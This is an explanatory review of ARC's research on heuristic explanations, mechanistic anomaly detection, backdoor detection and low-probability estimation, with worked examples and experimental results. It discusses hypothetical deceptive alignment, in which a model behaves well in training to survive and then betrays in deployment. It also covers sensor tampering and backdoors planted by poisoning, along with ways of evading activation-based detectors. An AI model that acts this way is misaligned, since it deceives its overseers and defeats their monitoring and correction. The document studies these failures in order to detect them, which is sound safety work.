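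A proof has to allow for every way parts of the network might interact, including interactions that don't matter. Each one adds an error term, which we have to assume is as large as it could be. These worst-case errors add up, so the bound becomes looser. The underlying difficulty is proving that structure is absent. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be zeros, but nobody has proved it.

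The presumption of independence avoids this, since it needs no proof that a link is absent. It gives an estimate of a tenth for π, which anyone who finds a pattern can revise. Interpretability researchers already reason this way informally. If they find that a neuron detecting curves feeds a later neuron that also detects curves, they conclude that the first helps the second, without proving that no other neuron cancels the signal.

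Another post from ARC gives a simple example of revising an estimate. Suppose we want to estimate the sum of twenty unknown digits. Each digit averages 4.5, so the first estimate is 90. We then learn that the first two digits are 5 and 4. The new estimate is 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5, which is still 90. If both had been 9, it would have been 99. Learning a digit replaces only that digit's 4.5 in the estimate, and learning all twenty makes the estimate exact.

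This treats a rare combination differently from the way coverage does. In the toy model with the term 10·(C and D), an estimate derived from the formula includes the term even if C and D have never occurred together in a sample. The estimate will be wrong if C and D are linked and nobody has noticed. But someone who knows the computation knows where to look for the link, whereas someone who has seen only typical outputs doesn't know the term exists.

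### ARC's two tests of an explanation

ARC judges an explanation by the mechanistic estimates it makes possible, which are estimates of a model's average behaviour deduced from its weights. By one test, a good mechanistic estimate should be at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. If the output has variance V, the average of n random runs has an expected squared error of V/n. For a model that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 runs typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

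ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses the name "matching sampling principle" for the claim that such estimates always exist. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but an example shows what it rules out. Suppose an explanation implies an average output of 0, and the model then returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, whereas a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the model's structure implies that the other inputs resemble those 100.

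An explanation could pass this test just by stating the right average, so ARC also requires the same explanation to give good estimates for randomly chosen questions about the model. ARC also limits the explanation's length to roughly the model's parameter count.

The other test, surprise accounting, resembles description length but measures how surprising the behaviour is given how the model works. It adds the bits needed to state the explanation and the bits of surprise that remain afterwards. ARC illustrates it with a random-looking network of AND, OR and NOT gates that returns TRUE for all 256 possible eight-bit inputs.

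| What the explanation points out | Bits to state it | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate returns TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so knowing that the last gate is an OR removes more than half of the surprise. The pattern of NOT gates helps very little by itself, since it takes 15 bits to state and removes about 15 bits of surprise. But together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that the bottom half of the network is the negation of the top half. On every input, one half returns TRUE, so the final OR does too.

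The shortest description of the outputs is "always TRUE", which fits perfectly and is much shorter than 23 bits, but it doesn't explain why this particular arrangement of gates behaves that way. Surprise accounting requires an explanation that does. It also suggests when to stop looking, because there is no reason to expect a better explanation if the total matches the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. Even a lookup table is acceptable if the network has memorised its answers and no other explanation has a lower total.

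The totals in the example depend on assuming, before looking at the circuit, that each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR. For a trained network, it is less obvious which starting assumptions to use.

### What ARC could explain in its smallest networks

In January 2026, ARC released a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters as test cases. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes an attempt to explain three of them, which are recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each.

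The smallest of the three has two hidden neurons and 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. The difference between its two output scores is

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls in. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. In four of the regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to establish this. In the other two, the two coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network can be wrong only if x₀ and x₁ are almost equal. Calculating the size of that sliver gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, in agreement with the measured rate. Random sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

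The surprise adds up to about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the 10 parameters and the sizes of four of them adds 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in four regions adds 4, and finding them nearly equal in the other two adds about 22. ARC considers this a full understanding, because training plausibly needed about that many bits of optimisation to produce the network.

The next network has four hidden neurons and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region separately would already take too many bits, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to combine the checks. This roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They believe they more or less understand the network, though they are less sure of this.

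The largest of the three has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers could account for only five of its neurons. One approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, or zero if none of those is positive. Another stores how much the latest number raises that maximum. A third stores how far the latest number falls short of the maximum so far. The other two make the same comparison, but each leaves one recent number out of the maximum.

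Such "leave-one-out" maxima are useful for this task because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the second largest then becomes the maximum. The researchers used this idea to hand-build a network with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to their own design. The other 11 trained neurons are mostly more densely connected, and the errors from treating small weights as zero grow as the neurons get more complicated. Most importantly, the partial account doesn't give a good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC would regard an estimate that matched sampling as a major research breakthrough.

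A one-line explanation of this network, "It returns the position of the second-largest number", is right for 95.3% of inputs, which is good coverage. But it doesn't show which inputs make up the other 4.7% or why the network fails on them. Even for a network this small, explaining those failures is much harder than explaining the rest of its behaviour.

### A complete explanation or a readable one

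Most interpretability researchers accept that a readable explanation has to leave things out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that an explanation too complex for people to understand may be correct without giving any insight. A short explanation also lets a person notice a suspicious mechanism they had not thought to ask about.

ARC, by contrast, wants to capture all the structure that training put into a model, even if the explanation is as long and unreadable as the model itself. An algorithm, not a person, would then use the explanation to answer questions. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano distinguishes this learned structure from the vast amount of unstructured detail in a model's behaviour, which an algorithm could calculate when needed. He expects ARC's methods to use more computing power on larger models, but he doesn't expect them ever to discard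 fine detail.

He gives the example of a chess program that sometimes isn't trying to win. Such an explanation would never include a statement that the program isn't trying. But it would include whatever normally makes the program play well, so an estimate of the program's chance of winning a particular game would be lower in games where it wasn't trying.

The long explanation is better suited to rare mechanisms, since they don't have to be cut for brevity. But someone still has to ask the right question. In the chess example, the question about winning is obvious. For a language model, a researcher would have to define the harmful outcome precisely enough for an algorithm to estimate its probability. A reader of a short explanation doesn't need that definition, but will see only the mechanisms its writer kept.

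### Can anyone find a complete explanation?

Christiano argues for this by first considering random search. If explaining a behaviour of a model with 175 billion parameters takes no more than 175 billion parameters, then a random search for the explanation should take no longer than a random search for the model. Developers don't find models by random search, but a similar argument may apply to training in small steps. If a good explanation exists at one step, and the next step changes the model only slightly, a small change to the explanation should be enough to explain the new model. ARC considers it plausible that this argument extends to gradient descent, which developers use to train models.

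Christiano also gives a counterexample to the claim that explanations are always smaller. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to state. Some regularities in a large grid come from a single pattern, which could take more bits to describe than the rules. But the pattern affects the behaviour only because the grid is large enough for it to appear by chance, so a search that uses as much computing as the simulation should find it. The revised conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more computing than finding the model and running it.

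ARC later made this a formal goal. In the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, a second algorithm builds the explanation during training and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If explaining took as long as training, the total time would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

Explaining a network may require watching its training. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If the same could happen to a network's weights, studying only the finished weights might be hopeless. In a personal account of the research at ARC, Mike Winer therefore hopes to record each piece of structure as training adds it.

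In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, says he thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. His evidence is that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result they have studied. But he puts the chance that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it at "still less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks it may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

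David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, puts the chance close to zero. His main objection concerns facts that a model can learn only from data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. A full explanation would involve an election and the history behind it, none of which is in the network. An explanation of the model therefore has to take some regularities as given. But if it also took "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, it would be useless for detecting a model that only pretends to behave well. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which regularities to take as given.

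He also doubted that the search would look in the right places. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. A search rewarded for deeper explanations could waste its effort deriving Newton's theory, which plays no part in the model, before it reached a mechanism for deception. Restricting the search to what "the model itself understands" might avoid this, but he wasn't sure that the phrase has a clear meaning, especially for a network that only finds second-largest numbers.

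ARC replied in 2026 that its plans had changed since Matolcsi left. It now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system and to take facts as given only when they concern the outside data. For example, it would need to explain how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning, since this follows from the rules and the two players' programs. It would not need to explain why "Obama" follows "Barack", since that is a fact about the data. ARC also prefers the simplest facts that are sufficient. The claim "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts about the data should not select it.

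ARC's answer on the use of effort was that it no longer wants a separate explanation for each behaviour. It wants a single explanation that covers the structure of the whole model, which would remove the need to choose which behaviours deserve attention. ARC concedes that it would still have to choose which facts about the data to record. It wants to record roughly the facts that the model has learned, and hopes that whatever helps predict the model's performance will include them.

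The reply makes the objection more precise but doesn't yet answer it. Data and computation are easy to tell apart in AlgZoo, where researchers chose the input distribution. But a language model's weights mix memorised facts with procedures for using them, and ARC has not tested whether it can separate the two. ARC plans to try once it can explain networks that do purely computational tasks, but the 432-parameter network suggests it is still far from being able to explain them.

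### Would a mechanism that never paid off in training be found?

ARC's tests don't by themselves guarantee that an explanation will include a rare mechanism. In the toy model, the omitted term acts on one input in a million and adds 10, so leaving it out shifts the estimated average by only 0.00001. Random sampling would need about 20 billion inputs to bring its typical error down to that level, so an explanation without the term could match sampling at any smaller budget. If the mechanism never acted on the training distribution, omitting it would not change the average, and no sampling budget would be large enough to reveal the omission. Surprise accounting would not penalise the omission either, because leaving the mechanism out would add no surprise about the training behaviour.

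ARC hopes instead to explain the weights and how they came about. Whether that would work depends on where the mechanism came from. It may have been useful early in training, as seems to have happened in the 18 bracket models that judged unfamiliar strings by their first symbol. Someone who recorded the structure as training added it might notice the mechanism then and keep it in the explanation after the model learned to suppress it. A backdoor that an attacker introduces through poisoned training examples would also lower the training error at some point. A backdoor that an attacker writes directly into the finished weights would not appear in the record of training.

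A mechanism might also be a by-product of useful ones. A model that checks whether it could get away with something harmful might rely on the same planning and prediction it uses for ordinary tasks. A complete explanation would have to cover planning and prediction, and might imply what they would do together on a new input even if it never listed that combination. A short explanation could describe only their usual effects, and so leave out how they might combine.

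One sceptic in the discussion of Matolcsi's objections doubted that this would be enough. Training keeps what is useful because it selects everything by one measure, performance. A search for explanations would have to account for deceptive behaviour that contributes nothing to performance, without also spending effort on countless other things that contribute nothing. ARC answers that deception requires complicated internal machinery, which training must have built and a complete explanation would therefore include. This answer is more convincing for the machinery than for the rare condition that triggers it, which may take only a few bits of the weights to specify.

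No worked example settles which explanation to prefer. Winer says that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial case of identifying structure in a model and supplying it to an estimator. He would consider good examples in simple models a big success, and continued failure to find them "a huge red flag".

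## Can the omitted mechanisms show that an input is being handled in an unusual way?

An incomplete explanation can still help show that a mechanism it omits has acted. In the toy model, the explanation "A + B" never gives a value above 2, so a researcher who sees an output of 10 can conclude that something else contributed, even without knowing that C and D exist. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same idea to neural networks. It aims to flag inputs on which a model reaches its output in an unusual way, even if the output looks normal.

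Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs rather than unusual processing. ARC points out that a model may process an innocuous input abnormally or an outlier normally. Mechanistic detection also doesn't require understanding what any mechanism means, only checking whether the usual ones account for the output.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano introduced the idea with a diamond in a vault. Several cameras watch the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour, which helps the owner choose a plan for protecting it. In the trusted data, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. Its atoms stay in a stable arrangement and the cameras pick up the light it reflects. But a robber could swap the diamond for a fake between two frames, or tamper with the cameras. The model may correctly predict the same images in each case, so its output doesn't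 show whether the diamond is safe.

The reasons behind the images do differ. After a swap, the picture stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, not because the diamond's atoms kept their stable arrangement. Christiano suspects that a robber can't steal the diamond and still have it appear undisturbed for the normal reason. This would hold even if the replica matched the diamond atom for atom, because the normal explanation relies on the diamond withstanding small disturbances, and the swap is a huge disturbance engineered to leave no trace. ARC therefore hopes to learn the normal reason from trusted data and check whether it applies to each new prediction.

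### Dropping what the trusted data can do without

A real explanation would contain many mechanisms, and a few of them might be bad. Tampering may have some small probability even in carefully chosen data, so a good explanation of the model could include it. Nobody knows in advance which mechanisms are the bad ones. The procedure that ARC proposes is to distrust any mechanism that accounts for very little of the behaviour on trusted data:

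1. Explain the behaviour, here "the diamond appears safe", on a trusted dataset.
2. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of the behaviour that bad mechanisms could account for in that dataset.
3. Admit every sub-explanation, meaning any selection of the explanation's mechanisms, that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour.
4. On a new input x, find the admitted sub-explanation that accounts for the least of the behaviour, and flag x if that amount is too small.

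score(x) = minimum, over admitted sub-explanations S, of the share of the behaviour on x that S accounts for

Taking the minimum makes the test cautious. If bad mechanisms account for less than ε in total, then the set of all good mechanisms is an admitted sub-explanation. When the diamond appears safe only because of tampering, that set accounts for none of the behaviour, so the score is 0 regardless of the other sub-explanations. The procedure therefore flags every such case if the explanation is correct and lists tampering separately. It may also flag harmless inputs.

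Suppose that the diamond can appear safe for four reasons, and that exactly one of them applies to each input:

| Reason the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 60% |
| The lock stops the robber | 30% |
| A guard stops the robber | 9.99% |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.01% |

With ε = 0.1%, a sub-explanation must keep at least 99.9% of the behaviour. Dropping tampering leaves 99.99%, which is enough. Dropping the guard leaves only 90.01%, and dropping either of the other two reasons leaves even less. Tampering is therefore the only reason a sub-explanation can omit, so the procedure flags only tampering.

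Now suppose that the explanation lists 1,000 ways in which the guard can stop a robber, each with a share of 0.00999%. Dropping any one of them leaves more than 99.99%, so each is missing from some admitted sub-explanation. The procedure now flags every input on which the guard succeeds. This raises the flagged share of all inputs from 0.01% to 10%, and only one flagged input in 1,000 involves tampering.

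No other ε would help. The procedure drops tampering only if ε is at least 0.01%, and each of the guard's methods is slightly rarer than that. Rarity alone therefore can't separate harmful mechanisms from harmless ones.

ARC acknowledges the problem but considers these false alarms mild and manageable. One remedy is cleaner data. If tampering accounted for only 0.0001% of the trusted behaviour, an ε of 0.001% would let the procedure drop tampering but none of the guard's methods. This requires confidence that tampering explains no more than one trusted case in 100,000, and the explanation could not contain any harmless mechanism that rare.

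The other remedy is to have the AI system propose plans that succeed for roughly the same mix of reasons as in the trusted data. The procedure could then evaluate a batch of plans together. If the guard's 1,000 methods appear in their usual proportions, no admitted sub-explanation leaves more than 0.1% of the batch's successes unexplained, but if half of the plans rely on tampering, the sub-explanation that omits tampering leaves half of the successes unexplained.

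### How finely to divide an explanation

The two versions of the example describe the same model and vault, and differ only in how finely the explanation divides the guard's work. An even finer division would make the procedure useless. Suppose a sub-explanation could be any rule for accepting some inputs and rejecting others. In a trusted dataset of a million inputs, the rule "everything except this one" keeps 99.9999% of the behaviour. For each input, the procedure could then find an admitted sub-explanation that fails on it, so it would flag every input. ARC therefore wants choosing a sub-explanation to resemble picking terms from a sum, rather than training a classifier that can pick out individual cases.

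If the division is too coarse, the procedure has the opposite problem and never flags anything. When the explanation has a single mechanism, such as "the model works out what will happen in the vault and predicts the resulting images", there is nothing to drop, and that mechanism also accounts for the images after tampering.

Explanations of real models seem more likely to be too fine. In the pruned attribution graph described earlier, the average discarded node accounted for about 0.02% of the behaviour. With ε = 0.1%, the procedure could drop any four such nodes at once, so it would flag inputs that relied heavily on one of them.

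In a proposal for experiments on anomaly detection, Erik Jenner and colleagues describe a similar approach as a search for an explanation that works on the trusted data but fails on the new input. They note that an anomalous mechanism has no generally accepted formal definition, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem.

### Good solutions that are new

False alarms become more serious when an AI system has to do something that never happened in the trusted data. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case. A clever defence against a robber would then account for none of the trusted behaviour, just like tampering, so the procedure would flag both as suspicious.

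In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a post about ARC's plans, Matolcsi imagines that a robber attacks with a swarm of nanobots and an AI system saves the diamond by building its own swarm. He finds it hard to believe that any boundary would count this battle as "the usual reason" and still exclude tampering. He also expects false alarms in much more ordinary cases, such as a robber with a slightly different drill, while his former colleagues expected them only in more outlandish ones. But he adds that without a working algorithm it is hard to say what they disagree about.

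ARC thinks the procedure could be useful despite this. An AI system that has to keep the diamond on camera through familiar mechanisms might still find plans that no human could understand, and for some purposes it is enough to flag everything new and have people check it. ARC also proposes using a second sensor to avoid flagging good solutions.

Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of a camera. If the diamond is safe, both sensors give normal readings, whether nobody came or the AI system stopped a robber. In both cases, the readings are normal because the diamond is safe. A robber who takes the diamond has to tamper with the camera and the plate to keep their readings normal, and those readings are then caused by the tampering.

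The revised procedure is therefore based on why the sensors agree. A sub-explanation must still account for 1 − ε of the agreement on the trusted data. It must also account for each sensor's reading separately on the new input. Among the sub-explanations that meet both conditions, the procedure finds the one that accounts for the least of the agreement on the new input.

For a new kind of defence, the sub-explanation must include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety, because without it neither reading makes sense. It must also include the link from the diamond's safety to the sensors' agreement, because that link accounts for almost all the agreement in the trusted data. Together these links explain why the sensors agree now, so the procedure doesn't flag the defence.

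The sub-explanation can keep the links from tampering to each sensor but drop the link from tampering to the sensors' agreement, because that link accounts for almost nothing in the trusted data. When tampering makes the sensors agree on a new input, the sub-explanation can't account for the agreement, so the procedure flags the input.

This works only if one can keep a mechanism's effect on each of the two sensors while dropping its effect on how they vary together. In 2022, ARC thought this was plausible for simple heuristic explanations that track averages, variances and correlations, but had mostly set the proposal aside until it knew more about what its explanations would look like.

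Matolcsi describes a related proposal that relies on tampering being fragile. Deleting half the steps in an honest plan may let the robber get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree with each other. If the plan is to tamper with two cameras, deleting half its steps may leave one showing the diamond and the other an empty vault. So if the model predicts such a contradiction for any subset of a plan's steps, the plan probably involves tampering.

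He calls the idea clever but has several doubts. As far as he knows, nobody at ARC has worked out how to do this with explanations. Researchers could also try simpler versions without ARC's theory, such as deleting random parts of a plan or adding noise to a model's activations. Checking every subset would take too long, since a plan of 40 steps has about a trillion subsets, although he expects an efficient search could avoid checking them all.

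The test might also miss an AI system that hires people to do the tampering, because carrying out half of that plan might lead to no tampering, and so to no contradiction. As Matolcsi understands it, ARC would respond by deleting parts of the explanation, such as "the people will tamper with one camera", instead of parts of the plan. But an explanation of an honest defence also relies on facts such as gravity being constant, and he has no idea whether the predicted images would stay coherent without that fact.

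His last doubt is about a robber who also tampers. An honest AI system that protects both cameras would fail the test, because half of its plan protects only one of them. He reports that ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution yet.

### A model that behaves well only while it is tested

ARC hoped that the same procedure would catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal. ARC's example is a video-prediction model whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. It predicts accurately in training in order to survive, then deliberately gives wrong answers in deployment to help a robot rebellion.

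In training, the model decides to answer honestly on every input, so that decision accounts for none of the variance in its outputs. The variance comes from the model's beliefs about each video. In deployment, the variance comes from the model's strategy. ARC hopes that an explanation would treat these as different mechanisms, even though they use the same parts of the network. Developers could then flag the input, shut the model down and retrain it on that input. ARC concedes that this may not be enough if a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can judge the flagged output well enough to correct it.

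Matolcsi objects that the model's motive is the same in both cases. It always does whatever is currently most useful for gaining long-term power, so it behaves well in training and turns to betrayal in deployment. The betrayal therefore happens for "the usual reason" if that phrase is defined broadly, but if it is defined narrowly, the procedure may again flag anything unfamiliar. The model may also have sabotaged small things in training without anyone noticing, in which case the betrayal would not be entirely new.

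This disagreement again depends on how finely the explanation divides the behaviour. If "do whatever serves the goal" is one mechanism, it accounts for everything the model did in training, so the procedure can't drop it and doesn't flag the betrayal. If the explanation has two mechanisms, "behave well when betrayal would fail" and "betray when it would succeed", the second accounts for none of the training behaviour. The procedure can then drop it, and so flags the betrayal.

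Jenner and colleagues give a reason to prefer the finer division. They argue that a crucial part of the explanation for a model's behaviour during an attempted takeover is that it now thinks it can succeed, which was never the case in training. But a division that fine might also separate "help with a familiar kind of request" from "help with a new kind". Matolcsi accepts that some division might catch betrayal without too many false alarms, but he never understood why ARC believed that one had to exist.

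ARC often considers a simpler problem that uses a second model to define anomalies. As Matolcsi describes it, a trusted model T is slow but reliable, while an untrusted model U solves the same tasks much faster. The detector has to flag any input on which U's answer differs from T's, but it has to be as fast as U, so it can't run T. In principle, U contains enough information to predict T's answers, since it normally gives the same ones.

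Matolcsi doubts that anyone could find that information. In chess, T could be a search through every possible continuation, and U a fast neural network. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching U's activations to steps in the search. So even a precise definition of an anomaly doesn't solve the problem of detecting one.

### Tests on "quirky" language models

Most experiments use simpler methods than ARC's procedure. They look for inputs on which the model's internal activity is statistically unusual, without building an explanation and dropping parts of it. EleutherAI, an AI research group, designed one such test with "quirky" language models, which it trained to answer questions in two ways depending on a name in the prompt. The model is trained to answer as accurately as it can when the name is Alice, and to use a rule that only sometimes gives the right answer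 when the name is Bob. The detector learns from easy questions with Alice's name, and then has to pick out Bob's prompts among harder questions.

The usual score for such a detector is AUROC, the probability that it rates a random anomalous input as more unusual than a random normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In EleutherAI's first study, in 2023, a simple detector averaged 0.95, but it could have scored this well just by detecting the names Alice and Bob in the prompts. The group then replaced each name with 16 others and used different names for the trusted and test prompts, which made detection harder on many datasets.

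Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a wide range of detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The baseline detectors compare a new prompt's activations with those on the trusted prompts. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the trusted average with less weight on directions in which the trusted activations vary a lot. Another uses the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a prompt is compared with its nearest neighbours.

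The attribution detectors apply the same two measures to causal effects. For each attention head, they estimate how much ablating the head would change the model's preference for "yes" over "no". A prompt then stands out if the answer depends on an unusual combination of heads. This is closer to ARC's question of why the model gave its answer, but it didn't work better on average:

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
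|---|---|---|
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Activations, using all test prompts | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The detector in the last row was also given all the test prompts, without labels, so it could look for directions in which they vary more than the trusted prompts do. That might help to find past anomalies in stored data, but a detector that has to catch an anomaly the first time it occurs can't use this information.

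The scores behind these averages differ widely between datasets. With Mistral, EleutherAI found that the Mahalanobis detector using activations scored 1.00 on questions about city populations and 0.99 on questions about which hemisphere a city is in. An attribution detector scored 0.91 and 0.85 respectively. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the activation detector scored only 0.57, while the attribution detector scored 0.93. The two approaches evidently pick up different information, but simple ways of combining them gave little or no improvement.

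With Llama, the best detector for each arithmetic dataset scored 1.00, but on the other datasets the detectors averaged between 0.42 and 0.53. On some of those datasets, Llama hadn't learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was nothing to detect. It had learned to do so for questions about population and sentiment, but Johnston and colleagues report best scores of only 0.58 and 0.74 on those.

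Two datasets also contained an extreme, unintended shift. In SciQ, a set of science questions, almost all the easy questions had the answer "true" and almost all the hard ones "false". The best score for Mistral on SciQ was 0.64. The population questions had a similar reversal, but the best score there was 0.99, so such a shift doesn't always prevent detection.

The most relevant results come from questions where Bob's rule happens to give the right answer, because the output should then be the same for both names. On Mistral, the strongest detector scored 0.926 on these questions, compared with 0.964 on questions where the two answers differ. It could therefore detect a difference inside the model that the output didn't show. But this difference may come from how the model represents the two groups of names, not from its use of the unreliable rule.

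The rule was not a rare mechanism either, since the models saw Bob-like prompts throughout fine-tuning. Only the detector's trusted data excluded them. EleutherAI also looked for the part of the network that switches between the two behaviours, and found a connection between two late MLPs that seems to play a large role on several datasets. Finding it required matched pairs of Alice and Bob prompts, which a detector of unknown anomalies would not have.

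An AUROC of 0.85 is also too low for detecting rare events. Suppose that normal and anomalous inputs have bell-shaped score distributions of the same width, and that one input in 10,000 is anomalous. A threshold that flags 1% of normal inputs would catch about a fifth of the anomalies. In a million inputs, the detector would catch about 20 of the 100 anomalies and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be effective in low-stakes applications, but that high-stakes ones probably need better detectors and tests.

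### Comparing which weights two inputs depend on

An attacker can also evade detectors that read activations by crafting inputs that produce normal-looking activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead tests whether the model's output on a new input depends on the same weights as its outputs on trusted inputs, without using activations.

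They sample many slightly altered versions of the model's weights and record the loss, a measure of the model's error, on the new input and on each trusted one. Since the right answer for the new input may be unknown, they measure the loss there against the model's own original answer. They then calculate

score(x) = average, over trusted inputs z, of the correlation between the loss on z and the loss on x

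and flag x if the score is low. For example, a classifier may recognise aeroplanes by their shape, but also answer "aeroplane" whenever it sees a small checkerboard that an attacker has trained it to react to. A change in the weights that weakens shape recognition raises the loss on ordinary pictures of aeroplanes but should have much less effect on a picture with the checkerboard. The losses are then only weakly correlated, even though the answer is the same. For images, the method works better if it averages the correlations within each class and takes the highest, because a normal picture should resemble at least one class.

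Keenan and colleagues report an average Defense Effectiveness Rating of 0.93 on BackdoorBench, a benchmark for defences against backdoors in image classifiers. The average covers seven attacks and four datasets, and the next best method scored 0.83. On language models, they report an AUROC of at least 0.98 across several types of backdoor, even where obfuscation caused the detectors that rely on activations to fail. These scores are much better than those for quirky models, but the tasks and models differ, so the scores don't show that the method would have done better on EleutherAI's test.

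Their explanation for the result resembles the earlier argument about coverage. Some changes to the weights greatly affect the loss on trusted inputs, while others, in what they call flat directions, barely affect it. A hidden mechanism that depended heavily on the sensitive directions would harm normal performance, so it should depend mostly on the flat ones. It therefore has little influence on the loss on trusted inputs, just as a rare mechanism contributes little to the variance.

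The same reasoning applies to a harmless mechanism that the trusted inputs never use. In preliminary tests, the method of Keenan and colleagues also detected out-of-distribution images, which need not involve anything harmful. Such a detector is useful for noticing anything new, but it might also flag the nanobot defence. Not all the backdoors were rare in training, because one of the main comparisons used classifiers trained on data that was 5% poisoned.

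### How well backdoors represent the real problem

Backdoors are convenient for such tests because researchers know exactly which inputs are anomalous. ARC proposed them as a test in 2022, and suggested making the test harder by having the defender commit to a detection method before the attacker designs the backdoor. It expects that recognising a trigger when it appears is far easier than inspecting a model to find out whether it has a backdoor. ARC's later paper, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studies a formal notion of backdoors.

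But an attacker trains a backdoored model to misbehave when the trigger appears. Jenner and colleagues point out that a deceptive model might misbehave in deployment without such training. Some methods that work on backdoors would then be useless. Further training on trusted data can weaken a backdoor, but it makes no sense as a defence against a deceptive model, because the trusted data are just the model's normal training data.

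Tests could instead use distinctions that already exist in ordinary models. In one of ARC's examples, a language model continues a story by having a character answer a factual question incorrectly. The model may be unable to produce the right answer, or it may be predicting that the character wouldn't know it.

A commenter on the proposal by Jenner and colleagues suggested another test, using text that an attacker has optimised to make a model answer "170" to any arithmetic question. If the question is 78 + 92, the answer is correct, but the model may not have done the addition. The reply was that such cases are hard to interpret, because when the answer is right it is difficult to know how much the unusual mechanism contributed to it.

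### ARC's position in 2026

In 2022, ARC devoted about a third of its research to using heuristic explanations for anomaly detection. By 2026 it had largely moved on to the problem of finding explanations. In his account of ARC's research, Winer describes the anomaly detection work as "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tries to understand why models achieve a low loss. He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He can't say how it would work, and doesn't get the sense that anyone else at ARC can either. These are his own views, and he reports that many of his colleagues are still optimistic.

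Christiano gives a similar reason in *Returning to ARC*. He still believes explanations will help developers train models according to the causes of good observations, not just the observations. But ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently, because he thinks the main bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all.

Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. The main plan is to use explanations to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically, then train the model to lower that estimate. That plan doesn't require deciding whether each output has the usual cause.

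## Can the effect of rare mechanisms be estimated before it is seen?

ARC's main plan depends on estimating how often a model would fail in ways that nobody has observed, a problem ARC calls low probability estimation. Given a model, a distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no property of outputs, such as "would cause a catastrophe", the task is to estimate the probability that a random input leads to an output with that property. This probability is too small to measure by running the model on any practical number of random inputs.

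Knowing how the model works can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate how often a rare mechanism acts. In the toy model, the rare term acts only when C and D coincide, and each occurs on one input in 1,000. In 10,000 random inputs, C and D each occur about ten times, so each frequency can be estimated to within about 30%. Multiplying the two estimates gives about one in a million, typically to within 45%. Counting coincidences directly would take about 5 million inputs to reach the same precision. ARC gives a more extreme example, in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions that each hold for one input in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and ARC reckons that about 3 million samples would be enough to estimate it, compared with about 10¹⁸ for direct sampling.

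The multiplication is only as good as the assumption of independence. In general,

P(C and D) = P(C) · P(D) + covariance of C and D

If the covariance is 0.00001, the true probability is 0.000001 + 0.00001 = 0.000011, which is 11 times the estimate. This covariance corresponds to a correlation of only 0.01, and the 10,000 inputs would almost certainly not reveal it, since about 90% of samples that size contain no coincidence. The two frequencies alone are compatible with any joint probability from 0 to 0.001.

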